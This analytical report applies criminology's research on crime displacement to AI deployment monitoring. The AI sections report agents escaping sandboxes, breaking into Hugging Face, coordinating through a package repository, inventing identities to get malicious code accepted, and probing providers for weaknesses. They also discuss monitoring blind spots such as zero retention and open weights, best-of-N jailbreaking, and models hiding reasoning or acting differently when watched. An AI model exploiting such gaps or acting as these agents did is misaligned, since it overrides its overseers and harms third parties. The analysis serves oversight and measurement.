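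The clearing that PRODES recorded fell from nearly 28,000 square kilometres in 2004 to under 5,000 in 2012. Those totals can't show whether some clearing moved to forest that PRODES doesn't map.

An independent satellite map of tree loss could serve as the second measure here. A general map of tree loss can include burned forest and felled plantations, which PRODES excludes by design, so the two would disagree somewhat even without evasion. A gap that widened only after enforcement tightened would be stronger evidence of evasion than a large but steady one, although a run of bad fire years could also widen it.

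## How much harm moves when one place is protected: evidence from policing

Pollution rules sometimes pushed harm across a border and sometimes left it where nobody was measuring. Criminologists have spent decades studying the similar problem of how much of the crime that police or property owners prevent in one place moves elsewhere. Most of the evidence contradicts the common assumption that nearly all of it does, although the largest trial is less reassuring than the reviews.

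### The forms of displacement

Criminologists distinguish six forms of displacement, which Carvalho and Guerra (2025), in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, take from an earlier review. Suppose police add patrols to a street where a burglar works. Any of these could follow:

- **Place:** he breaks into homes on the next street.
- **Time:** he waits until the patrol has gone.
- **Target:** he stays on the street but switches from houses to parked vans.
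- **Method:** he stops forcing front doors and climbs in at the back.
- **Offence:** he gives up burglary and starts shoplifting.
- **Offender:** police arrest him, and another burglar takes over.

Researchers mostly check whether crime moved to another place, and much less often whether it moved to another time. A finding of "no displacement" therefore usually means that crime did not rise on nearby streets, though a burglar could still have switched to shoplifting across town.

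### Why an offender might not move

Economists often model an offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the effort and the risk of punishment. Suppose a pickpocket makes 100 an evening at a busy market, and the effort and risk are equivalent to losing 40. Extra patrols raise that 40 to 110, so he stops working there. He moves if the next-best place would bring in 60 with effort and risk still at 40, but gives up if it would bring in only 30. Whether he moves depends on his next-best option, which the patrols haven't changed.

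*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) lists several reasons why crime might not move. The profitable spots may be few, some offenders may dislike working elsewhere, and many crimes come from a passing emotion or opportunity. A man who would have started a fight outside a bar at midnight may not want to fight an hour later. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), gives the example of an industrial estate that is deserted after closing time. If the owners put up fences, better locks and automatic lights, the network expects many offenders to give up rather than look for another target.

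Protecting one place can even reduce crime in unprotected places, an effect that Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd described in 1994 as a diffusion of benefits. One explanation is that offenders don't know exactly where the extra patrols end, so they avoid the neighbouring streets too.

### What the reviews found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder to commit in a particular setting, for example with better locks or lighting. The 102 evaluations that allowed some check for displacement or diffusion contained 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. Where crime moved, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

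The 26% is a share of observations, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes happened elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the resulting percentages are only a general guide. The 102 evaluations came from a pool of more than 200, and the rest had not looked for displacement or diffusion.

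A trial designed to show that patrols reduce crime may be a poor way to find out where the crime went. *Measuring immediate spatial displacement* makes this argument using a well-known policing experiment in Minneapolis, and calls for studies designed specifically to measure displacement. Weisburd and colleagues later ran one in Jersey City, New Jersey, and published it in 2006. Police cracked down on two small areas, one known for drug dealing and the other for street prostitution, while researchers observed the surrounding blocks. They found no sign that crime had moved to those blocks, and some evidence that the blocks improved. Offenders told interviewers that they valued familiar territory. The study is good evidence about two street markets whose customers knew where to go, but it may not apply to a thief who can work anywhere.

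There is much more research on hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols on the few streets with the most crime. The 2019 edition of the main review, published by the Campbell Collaboration, which reviews research on social policy, covered 65 studies containing 78 tests. Of those tests, 62 reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. Braga and Weisburd (2020) report that the review found the programmes did not push crime into adjoining areas, where crime often fell unexpectedly too.

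The review's original estimate of the average effect was small, and smaller still in the randomised studies. Braga and Weisburd argue in *Does hot spots policing have meaningful impacts on crime?* that the standard statistic, which expresses effects in standard deviations, is misleading for studies of places. Using the ratio of crime rates instead, they estimate an average reduction of 16%. This estimate covers only the targeted places, not a whole city.

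Other reviews had similar findings. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, found that crime fell significantly where police concentrated their efforts, while changes in the surrounding areas were not statistically significant but tended towards diffusion. *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, a review of 56 studies on the policing of problems such as vandalism and street drinking, found that reductions in crime extended into surrounding areas. *Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area based interventions* reports virtually no displacement and fairly widespread diffusion around neighbourhoods in the New Deal for Communities, a regeneration programme in England.

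Blattman and colleagues doubt that this literature can settle whether crime moves to surrounding streets. The median study of hot-spot policing had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, too few to detect a small change across many surrounding streets. Some studies measured only the nearest one or two blocks, or measured the surroundings only after the extra patrols had ended. Of nine better studies with more than 15 control places, six found signs of diffusion and three found signs of displacement. Blattman and colleagues also note that eight of the 13 estimates for surrounding areas in one review had a p-value below 0.001, a precision that their own, far larger trial never reached. They suspect that the original studies understated their margins of error.

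### The Bogotá trial

In 2016 the city of Bogotá let Blattman and colleagues randomise a change in policing. They selected 1,919 street segments with moderate to high crime, each running from one intersection to the next. Police increased patrols on 756 of them for eight months, from about 92 to 169 minutes a day. The city also assigned 201 segments to better lighting and rubbish collection, and 75 segments were due to receive both measures. The police hired no new officers for the trial, and patrol time elsewhere fell very little.

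The researchers then estimated the effect on total crime in three steps:

1. On each segment with extra patrols, reported crime fell by 0.098 over the eight months, compared with a usual level of 0.743. Over 756 segments that is about 74 crimes. The lighting and rubbish collection prevented about 27 more, for a total of 101.
2. On segments within 250 metres of the extra patrols, reported crime rose by 0.017, or roughly one crime for every 59 segments. There were 52,095 of these segments, so the rise adds up to about 872 crimes. The equivalent figure for municipal services was 42, for a total of 914.
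3. Subtracting the 101 crimes prevented from the 914 added nearby leaves a net increase of 813, or about 2% of reported crime in the city.

There were so many nearby segments that a tiny change on each one added up to more than the much larger changes on the treated segments. For the same reason, a small error in the 0.017 estimate would change the total a great deal.

| Type of crime | Estimated net change | 95% confidence interval |
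|---|---|---|
| Property crime | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −894 to +347 |
| Homicide and sexual assault (part of violent crime) | −60 | −176 to +56 |
| All crime | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |

Every interval includes zero, so the trial does not establish that total crime, or even property crime, rose. It is stronger evidence against a large drop in crime. In the published version, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) conclude that the two measures together did not reduce total crime by more than 2%, much less than the city had expected.

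The difference between property and violent crime is somewhat better supported than either estimate alone (p = 0.071). Blattman and colleagues suggest that someone who steals for money still wants money when a patrol appears, whereas someone about to commit an assault in anger may calm down. If so, patrols would move thefts elsewhere but prevent assaults.

*Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) reanalysed the same data and found the opposite pattern. It argues that the original test for displacement was not valid. That test reshuffled the treatment assignments many times to see what differences chance could produce, but it assumed that patrols had no effect anywhere, even on the patrolled streets. The new analysis made each comparison using only streets that were untreated in both the real and the reshuffled assignment. It found signs that violent crime moved to streets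 within 125 metres, but no sign that property crime moved. After a correction for testing several distances, the result for violent crime was significant only at the 10% level.

The theory about thieves and angry men is plausible, but the Bogotá data don't establish whether it is true. The original estimates also depend on how the researchers modelled nearby treated streets. When they counted the treated streets within 250 metres, instead of recording only whether there were any, the estimated increase in crime near extra patrols became a small decrease, with a p-value above 0.95.

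A smaller trial in Medellín, Colombia, was also inconclusive. According to *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026), police increased patrols on 384 of 967 hot spots from about an hour to at least 105 minutes a day for six months. Blattman and colleagues report that the effects on those streets were small, and that the trial found no evidence of diffusion but could not rule out displacement.

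### Roadblocks in Fortaleza

Carvalho and Guerra found more encouraging results in Fortaleza, a large city in north-eastern Brazil. In 2012 and 2013 the state highway police set up 3,423 surprise roadblocks there, each lasting five or six hours. Officers stopped around 100 vehicles at a typical roadblock to check for drunk drivers, invalid licences, drugs and weapons.

Violent crime fell by 35% in the small area around an average roadblock. It rose by 6% immediately after the police left, which looks like displacement in time, but a drop below normal two to three days later cancelled out the rise. Carvalho and Guerra found no increase on blocks up to 1.5 kilometres away.

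Because the study was not randomised, its estimates assume that police did not choose times and places according to recent violence, which is reasonable for a traffic operation but hard to verify. Still, the study looked for displacement over a much wider area than one or two blocks, and in time as well as place.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, proposed a way to express the movement of crime as a single number. Their weighted displacement quotient uses three areas. A is the treated area, B is a buffer zone around it where displaced crime might go, and C is a control area that neither the measure nor any displacement should affect. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it, the formula is

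Quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The numerator is the change in the buffer relative to the control area, and the denominator is the corresponding change for the treated area. Suppose crime in the treated area falls from 1,000 to 500, crime in the buffer rises from 200 to 400, and crime in the control area stays at 10,000.

- Buffer: 400/10,000 − 200/10,000 = 0.02
- Treated area: 500/10,000 − 1,000/10,000 = −0.05
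- Quotient: 0.02 / −0.05 = −0.4

The treated area had 500 fewer crimes and the buffer had 200 more, so displacement offset 40% of the gain and total crime still fell by 300. In the earlier formula for moved harm, R × (s × m − 1), R is 500 and s × m is 0.4.

If crime fell in the treated area relative to the control, a positive quotient indicates diffusion and a quotient of zero means the buffer did not change. A quotient between 0 and −1 means displacement offset part of the gain. At −1, displacement offset the whole gain, and below −1 the intervention made things worse overall.

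The control area matters because crime may be changing across the whole city. Suppose the counts in A and B are the same as before, but crime in the control area falls from 10,000 to 8,000. Without the measure, crime would presumably have fallen to 800 in the treated area and 160 in the buffer. On that assumption, the measure prevented only 300 crimes in the treated area and added 240 in the buffer, so the quotient is −0.8.

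### When the quotient misleads

The quotient measures only displacement into the buffer. Suppose the 200 displaced crimes in the first example happen five kilometres away instead. The buffer's crime count stays at 200 and the quotient is zero, although displacement still offset 40% of the gain. If those crimes happen in the control area, its total rises to 10,200 and the quotient is about 0.008, which an analyst could report as slight diffusion.

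A larger buffer would catch more of the displaced crime, but it would also include more crime unrelated to the measure. A rise of 200 crimes is obvious in an area that normally has 200, but easy to miss in one that has 5,000 and varies by several hundred from year to year. Crime can also fall on some streets in a buffer and rise on others, which can leave the quotient near zero and hide both effects.

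Poor measurement in the buffer causes a similar problem. If police record every crime in the treated area but only a quarter of those in the buffer, recorded crime in the buffer rises from 50 to 100 and the quotient is −0.1. Four times as much crime moved as the quotient indicates. Under-reporting on this scale is realistic. In Blattman and colleagues' survey in Bogotá, only about 27% of the victims of most kinds of crime said they had reported it. But if the same share of crimes goes unreported everywhere, the quotient doesn't change, because the missing crimes cancel out.

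The quotient also becomes unstable when the treated area barely improves, because its denominator is then close to zero. In Bogotá, dividing the 914 crimes added nearby by the 101 prevented would give a ratio of about −9. Both numbers are too uncertain for this alarming ratio to mean much. An analyst should therefore report the underlying changes and their margins of error alongside the quotient.

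### When movement is likely

Crime is more likely to move when offenders have a close substitute for what they lost. Blattman and colleagues cite Melissa Dell's study of Mexico, in which drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased. Traffickers have a strong and lasting motive, and a route through the next municipality may serve them almost as well. The dealers in Jersey City also wanted to make money, but moving would have meant giving up territory they knew.

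How much harm moves also depends on how easily offenders can go elsewhere. In an experiment with drink-driving checkpoints in India, which Blattman and colleagues also cite, drunk drivers took other routes. A detour takes a driver a few minutes, whereas a burglar in a new district has to learn which homes are empty and how to get away.

Finally, offenders can avoid a protected place more easily if they know where and when it is protected. In Fortaleza, police varied the location and timing of the roadblocks to surprise drivers, and Carvalho and Guerra think this uncertainty may have helped limit displacement. A polluter near a provincial border, by contrast, knows where the province's responsibility ends.

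These cases differ in many other ways, so they don't show how much each condition contributes. Thieves in Bogotá may have been able to move fairly easily, since police added time on about two of the roughly 130 street segments in a patrol area, and a thief could find a similar street around the corner. Blattman and colleagues suggest protecting clusters of neighbouring streets instead, so that the nearest unprotected street is further away, but they did not test this.

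## Where AI use goes unmonitored, and whether risk moves there

There is good evidence that AI companies monitor some deployment surfaces far more closely than others, but much less that misuse has moved to the surfaces they can't see. A thief in Bogotá could avoid the extra patrols by walking to the next street. Similarly, in the summer of 2026, a bank that didn't want Anthropic to store its conversations with the company's most capable models could use another Claude model that the storage rule didn't cover, or buy from OpenAI instead.

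### Who can see what

The table shows the usual arrangements for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the autumn of 2026. It leaves out some newer systems that both companies were still testing.

| Deployment surface | Who stores conversations | What automated checks can examine | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat app | The developer | Patterns across many requests | The developer's reviewers |
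| API with storage | The developer | Patterns across many requests | The developer's reviewers |
| API with zero data retention | Only the customer, if it keeps logs | One request at a time | The customer |
| Claude Fable through Amazon's cloud | Amazon | Patterns across many requests | Amazon's reviewers |
| Internal use and test runs | The developer | Whatever the developer chooses to monitor | The developer's staff, and a few outside assessors |
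| Downloaded weights | Only the user | Nothing, unless the user installs a check | The user |

Consumer apps are among the best-monitored AI deployments. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic already stored users' prompts and Claude's replies on its Free, Pro and Max plans before it changed its rules for businesses. OpenAI also offers zero data retention only to businesses and developers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that the option does not extend to the Free, Plus, Go and Pro versions of ChatGPT.

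Businesses often use the models through an API, which lets their own software send requests. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log that shows business customers each time Anthropic staff open their conversations. The log leaves out safety classifiers and other automated processing, so customers can use it to count how often staff looked, but not to measure how much of their traffic the classifiers examined.

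Some monitoring continues under zero data retention. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its systems still screen each interaction but can't compare it with earlier ones. The company makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them. The French developer Mistral may monitor zero-retention customers less than OpenAI does. Its terms, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, allow abuse monitoring on its API except where a customer has zero retention.

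Cloud resellers add another company between the developer and the user. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out the terms for Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud division sells other developers' models. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS stores all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review whatever the classifiers flag. For OpenAI's closed models, it stores only the traffic that classifiers flag. A customer who uses both companies' models on Bedrock can therefore have a different level of coverage for each. AWS does not share the stored prompts and outputs with the developers, so neither can read the flagged conversations.

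Monitoring inside the companies grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, and its staff's use of the coding tool Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read a full transcript to decide whether a person should step in. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described monitoring in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools, so some settings were still unmonitored.

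Outsiders see less. Also in November, OpenAI named four organisations that would examine parts of its safety work from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four may get access to unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

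Nobody can monitor downloaded models centrally. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains that users can trivially switch off any filter that comes with the weights and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Even when customers run gpt-oss-120b on Bedrock, AWS exempts it from the storage rule for OpenAI's closed models.

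### How the retention rules changed in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring all traffic through its "Mythos-class" models to be stored for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. The rule covered Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but extra safeguards, particularly against cyber and biological misuse. It did not apply to Anthropic's models outside this class. The rule changed storage only for business customers with zero retention, because Anthropic or a cloud company already stored other customers' conversations.

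Anthropic justified the rule by pointing out that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each version has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 78%. A classifier that processes each request separately cannot detect that the same person sent the other 299.

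Larger operations are even harder to recognise from single requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an attack from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

The argument for storing data is convincing, but the choice of 30 days is less so. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic called for storage over a "meaningful period" without showing why that should be 30 days. Many regulated firms accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models, because letting another company hold their data meant they had to notify their own customers and rework contracts. Anthropic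 had expected resistance, writing in an August risk report quoted by Axios that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with the customer's keys. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can then act, for instance by restricting an account, and the customer can appeal by sharing the content.

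Anthropic announced a similar system on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under this system, customers keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts, automated systems scan them, and alerts go to the customer's security team. No Anthropic employee needs to read anything. The system was not yet ready, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention in the meantime. This suspended the June rule for those customers, leaving Anthropic without the stored data it had called necessary for detecting attacks spread over many requests. On Bedrock, the exemption lasts until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will store all Fable traffic for up to 30 days.

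The new system opened as a public beta on 23 November. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses, and that Anthropic's software makes "occasional 15-minute scans" of them. When a scan finds something, Anthropic receives an alert but can't open the related data. The customer gets what the company calls a Safety Case. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* lists its contents as harm categories, a case status and the ID numbers of flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

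On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and the data never leave its environment. Support for Microsoft's service was still to come. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds two details from the documentation:

- The arrangement covers requests through the main API, but not automatically the data that other features store, such as uploaded files, batch results and sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. This doesn't mean nobody monitors those features, since Anthropic may store their data on its ordinary terms.
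- The safety records sit in the customer's account in a protected format that its own staff can't read directly. A security team presumably needs separate logs to investigate a flagged transcript, and a firm that keeps none may struggle to confirm or dismiss an alert.

OpenAI has meanwhile gone further towards privacy. It started rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and was testing Private Inference by late November, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Private Inference processes requests inside isolated hardware, so OpenAI can't see them even while the model is working on them. Coverage need not fall if the company runs its safety checks inside the same hardware, but otherwise even the screening of single requests would stop.

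### What the changes do to a count

Suppose people misuse the accounts of zero-retention customers to cause harm 200 times a quarter, 100 times through single requests and 100 times through campaigns spread over many requests. Screening one request at a time catches 80 of the single-request harms but only 10 of the campaigns. With stored conversations, monitoring catches 60 of the campaigns. Half of the campaigns run through customers who qualify for the September exemption.

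| Arrangement | Single-request flags | Campaign flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention, before June | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| 30-day storage for everyone, from June | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Zero retention again for eligible customers, from September | 80 | 35 | 115 |
| Customer-held storage, with every alert counted | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Customer-held storage, with only confirmed alerts counted | 80 | 45 | 125 |

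There are 200 harms in every row. The June rule raises the count by more than half, which could look like a surge in misuse. The September exemption then lowers it by 18%, which could look like progress. (Like the earlier table, this one ignores any harm that the extra flags helped to prevent.)

A published coverage figure would not reveal any of this. Classifiers examine every request in all five rows, so a provider could truthfully report that it scans 100% of traffic, even though the detection rate for campaigns changes from row to row. An auditor would therefore need separate detection rates for misuse in a single request and misuse spread across many.

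The last two rows differ only in the counting rule. The final row assumes that eligible customers confirm half of the 30 alerts they receive about campaigns, although all 30 are correct. A bank might be slow to confirm that an attacker had used its credentials, or might lack the staff to investigate. Anthropic could instead count every alert, but since it can't read the conversations, it couldn't remove the false ones. Neither company explains in its announcement whether its published figures will include such alerts.

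### From uneven coverage to displacement

Uneven coverage makes a count unreliable even if nobody changes where they use AI. To conclude that a count-based target would also move harm to unmonitored deployments, we need four premises:

1. Somebody is under pressure to keep the count low.
2. The count covers some surfaces much better than others.
3. Companies, customers or abusers can move activity from the covered surfaces to the others.
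4. The activity does at least as much harm after it moves.

A safety measure can displace harm even when no target is attached to it. Anthropic's retention rule, for example, could have driven abusers elsewhere even if nobody had counted flags. The premise about pressure is therefore needed only for the claim about targets.

### Is anyone under pressure to keep the count low?

Counts of AI incidents seem to have begun to matter. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Even an allegation like this gives any developer a reason to worry about how many incidents its own records contain.

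Counting disclosed incidents also penalises companies that look for them. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, analyse 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules, most of them known because a developer or testing body published them. They warn that the sample depends on what was disclosed and can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. A company that searched thoroughly and published everything would have a longer record than an equally unsafe company that did neither.

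But a lawsuit that cites 80 incidents does not set a maximum, and the companies' decisions in 2026 don't look like attempts to lower a count. Anthropic adopted the June rule although it expected to lose business, and the rule should have increased the number of flags. OpenAI extended monitoring to more of its own test runs, which should also increase the number. Anthropic changed course in September because customers objected to giving up their data and a competitor offered an alternative. There is no sign that anybody wanted fewer flags. The lower detection rate for exempted customers was a side effect, like Facebook's loss of access to Messenger conversations after it introduced encryption.

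### Incidents that came to light late

Several incidents show how much can happen in an AI deployment before anyone counts it. In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI research model reached the open internet, found exposed credentials and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days, using a package repository as a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. ITPro reports that a wave of admissions about similar incidents followed, including one in which an agent hacked an Australian government website.

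OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. The new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the company ran the test itself and already knew what the attack looked like. An incident in September is better evidence in that respect. A model in training exploited a mistake in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the live internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

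The number of known incidents at Anthropic also grew after its first report. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Lemieux and Abouzeid, whose record runs to September, list four. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model practises breaking into a target, and the models had been told that they had no internet access. One of the models published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed.

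An outside laboratory found even earlier cases, dating back to March, in which agents with ordinary data-retrieval tasks probed public data providers for security weaknesses when normal retrieval failed. These agents weren't taking part in hacking exercises, so a company that monitored only its cyber evaluations would have missed the probing.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, provides a rate as well as a count. In late July it ran 122 evaluations with internet access deliberately switched on, using agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. In one case they invented identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. If the institute had reviewed only a random tenth of the runs (12), it would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing all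 10 runs with unsanctioned actions. Models may also behave differently when they believe somebody is watching, so a test run without unsanctioned actions is limited evidence about ordinary use.

These incidents are evidence of low coverage in the past, not of displacement, because nobody had pushed the agents from a monitored service into test environments. A developer with a target of zero known incidents for the first half of 2026 might well have met it without displacing any harm, because it hadn't yet looked for such incidents.

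### Can users move?

Business customers could avoid the storage rule. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic did not impose it on the latest version of Opus, another of its model lines. A firm could therefore keep zero retention without changing supplier, or it could switch to OpenAI, which offered zero retention on its most advanced models.

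Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcement gives the number of customers who left. The customers who complained most were banks, hospitals and law firms with legal duties of confidentiality. Anthropic notes that these organizations have long monitored their own staff for misuse, so their departure probably would not have moved the riskiest uses elsewhere.

Help Net Security explains that misuse of a company's stolen credentials is hard to catch without stored data, because each request looks ordinary on its own. But the thief usually can't control how the victim stores data. To benefit from weaker monitoring, he would have to know which companies had zero retention and steal from one of them. Some attackers could do that, but it takes much more effort than opening another app.

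AI companies' threat reports have described malicious actors who use several providers' models. Such actors can resume quickly after a ban because they already have accounts elsewhere. But a fraudster may write messages with one model and code with another because each is better at its task. To show displacement, investigators would need evidence that a ban by the first provider caused his use of the second model to rise, and the second provider may not know about the ban.

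X's limits on Grok are a simpler test of the idea. In January 2026 the social network limited image editing with Grok, xAI's AI model, but the separate Grok app stayed open. Someone who wanted to make an abusive image could switch to that app and try again within minutes. All three conditions that made crime likely to move were present: a close substitute, an easy route to it, and a clear boundary between the restricted and unrestricted places.

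Even so, the restriction alone doesn't show that anyone moved to the app. Some people who edited a stranger's photograph on X may have wanted the audience there, which the app doesn't provide in the same way. Others may have acted on impulse and might not have switched to the app. Abusive images on X could fall whether all, some or none of the abuse moved to the app. To find out how much moved, xAI would need to count abusive edits in the app before and after the restriction and compare the change with an estimate of what would have happened without the restriction.

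Anthropic itself moved some use to weaker monitoring when it restored zero retention for eligible customers. The company said it wanted to make the transition smooth, and the exemption was public. If those customers' accounts had produced unusually many flags before September, the exemption would have lowered the count by more than their share of use.

In the test-run incidents, the agents found new routes themselves. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who are criminologists, argue that each agent had a goal, found the permitted route blocked and substituted another. They also note the standard expectation in crime prevention that blocked routes lead to new ones. This is a useful warning for engineers who close one hole in a sandbox and leave another open. However, a burglar who moves to the next street was already doing harm, while an agent that turns to hacking after an ordinary download fails has started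 a new harm.

Lemieux and Abouzeid present their analysis as a check on whether criminological ideas plausibly fit the incidents, not as a causal test. Their closest evidence of a measured response to pressure is experimental work in which penalising models for their visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. The detection rate fell, but the behaviour did not move elsewhere. This suggests that a developer could meet a target for the number of suspicious thoughts in its models' transcripts by training the models to hide those thoughts. On this evidence, it is reasonable to predict that an AI safety target moves harm to other deployments, but the prediction still needs to be tested by measurement.

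### Is the destination less safe?

Whether risk moves to unmonitored AI depends heavily on what people are trying to do. People who want to make abusive images can readily switch to downloaded models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also count thousands of open-weight text models retrained specifically to disable safeguards. Each use could therefore easily do more harm if it moved from a monitored image service to a modified open-weight model.

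Switching to an open-weight model is more likely to hinder attackers when the cyberattack is sophisticated. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. An attacker who needs the most capable model would have to wait or accept a weaker one, and defenders could use the time to fix the vulnerabilities that the stronger model can find. In the earlier formula, this lowers m, the harm rate at the destination relative to the origin. The benefit is temporary, because next year's open-weight models may be capable enough, and nobody will be able to withdraw them once people have downloaded them.

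A move between two monitored services could raise or lower risk. A business that left Fable for OpenAI's zero-retention service in July gave up monitoring across requests, but OpenAI still screened each request. One that switched to Opus kept the same supplier and used a less capable model, which would presumably be less useful to an attacker who took over its account. An abuser who leaves a lax provider may move to a stricter one and be caught. The stricter provider's flagged-harm count would then rise, and a count-based target would make that provider look like the one with the safety problem.

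## How to detect displacement in AI deployment monitoring

Suppose an auditor learns that the operator in the A and B example has cut its flags from 800 to 400. Seven changes could have produced this drop, and only two of them reduce harm. To tell them apart, the auditor needs data beyond the count, some of which belongs to customers, cloud companies or rival providers.

### A coverage ledger

The easiest check is a coverage ledger, a table published beside the count that gives the number of uses, the coverage and the detection rate for every deployment surface. It also helps to list the flags before and after the counting rule is applied. The ledger below shows 5 million average uses moving from A to B.

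| Quarter and surface | Uses | Coverage | Detection rate | Flags raised | Flags counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, A | 10 million | 100% | 80% | 800 | 800 |
| First, B | 2 million | 0% | Unknown | 0 | 0 |
| Second, A | 5 million | 100% | 80% | 400 | 400 |
| Second, B | 7 million | 0% | Unknown | 0 | 0 |

The drop in flags looks much less impressive given that the share of all use that anyone examines fell from 83% to 42%. The auditor can estimate the harms on A by dividing its flags by its coverage and detection rate, which gives 400 / (1 × 0.8) = 500. The same calculation fails for B because it would require dividing by zero. The auditor can therefore tell from the ledger that use moved, but not how much harm moved with it.

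The detection rate is the hardest column to fill in. One way to estimate it is to hide known cases and count how many the system finds. In a similar test, *Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) relabelled 25%, 50% or 75% of confirmed animal collisions as ordinary crashes, then checked whether its method for estimating under-reporting recovered the gap. An AI auditor could mix confirmed misuse into ordinary traffic and count how many cases are flagged. This would probably overestimate the detection rate, because most confirmed cases are ones that monitoring was already able to catch.

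Detection also varies with the type of misuse. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, compared the company's safety classifiers with a separate model's judgement of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing extreme sexual and violent fiction, but only 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These percentages are not exact detection rates, because not every conversation in the groups broke a rule. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A single average for the whole surface would hide these differences.

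The ledger's rows must also be narrow enough to separate stored from unstored traffic. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, a business with zero data retention can switch on 30-day storage for one workspace, a separate area within its account. A ledger with one row per customer would combine that business's stored and unstored traffic.

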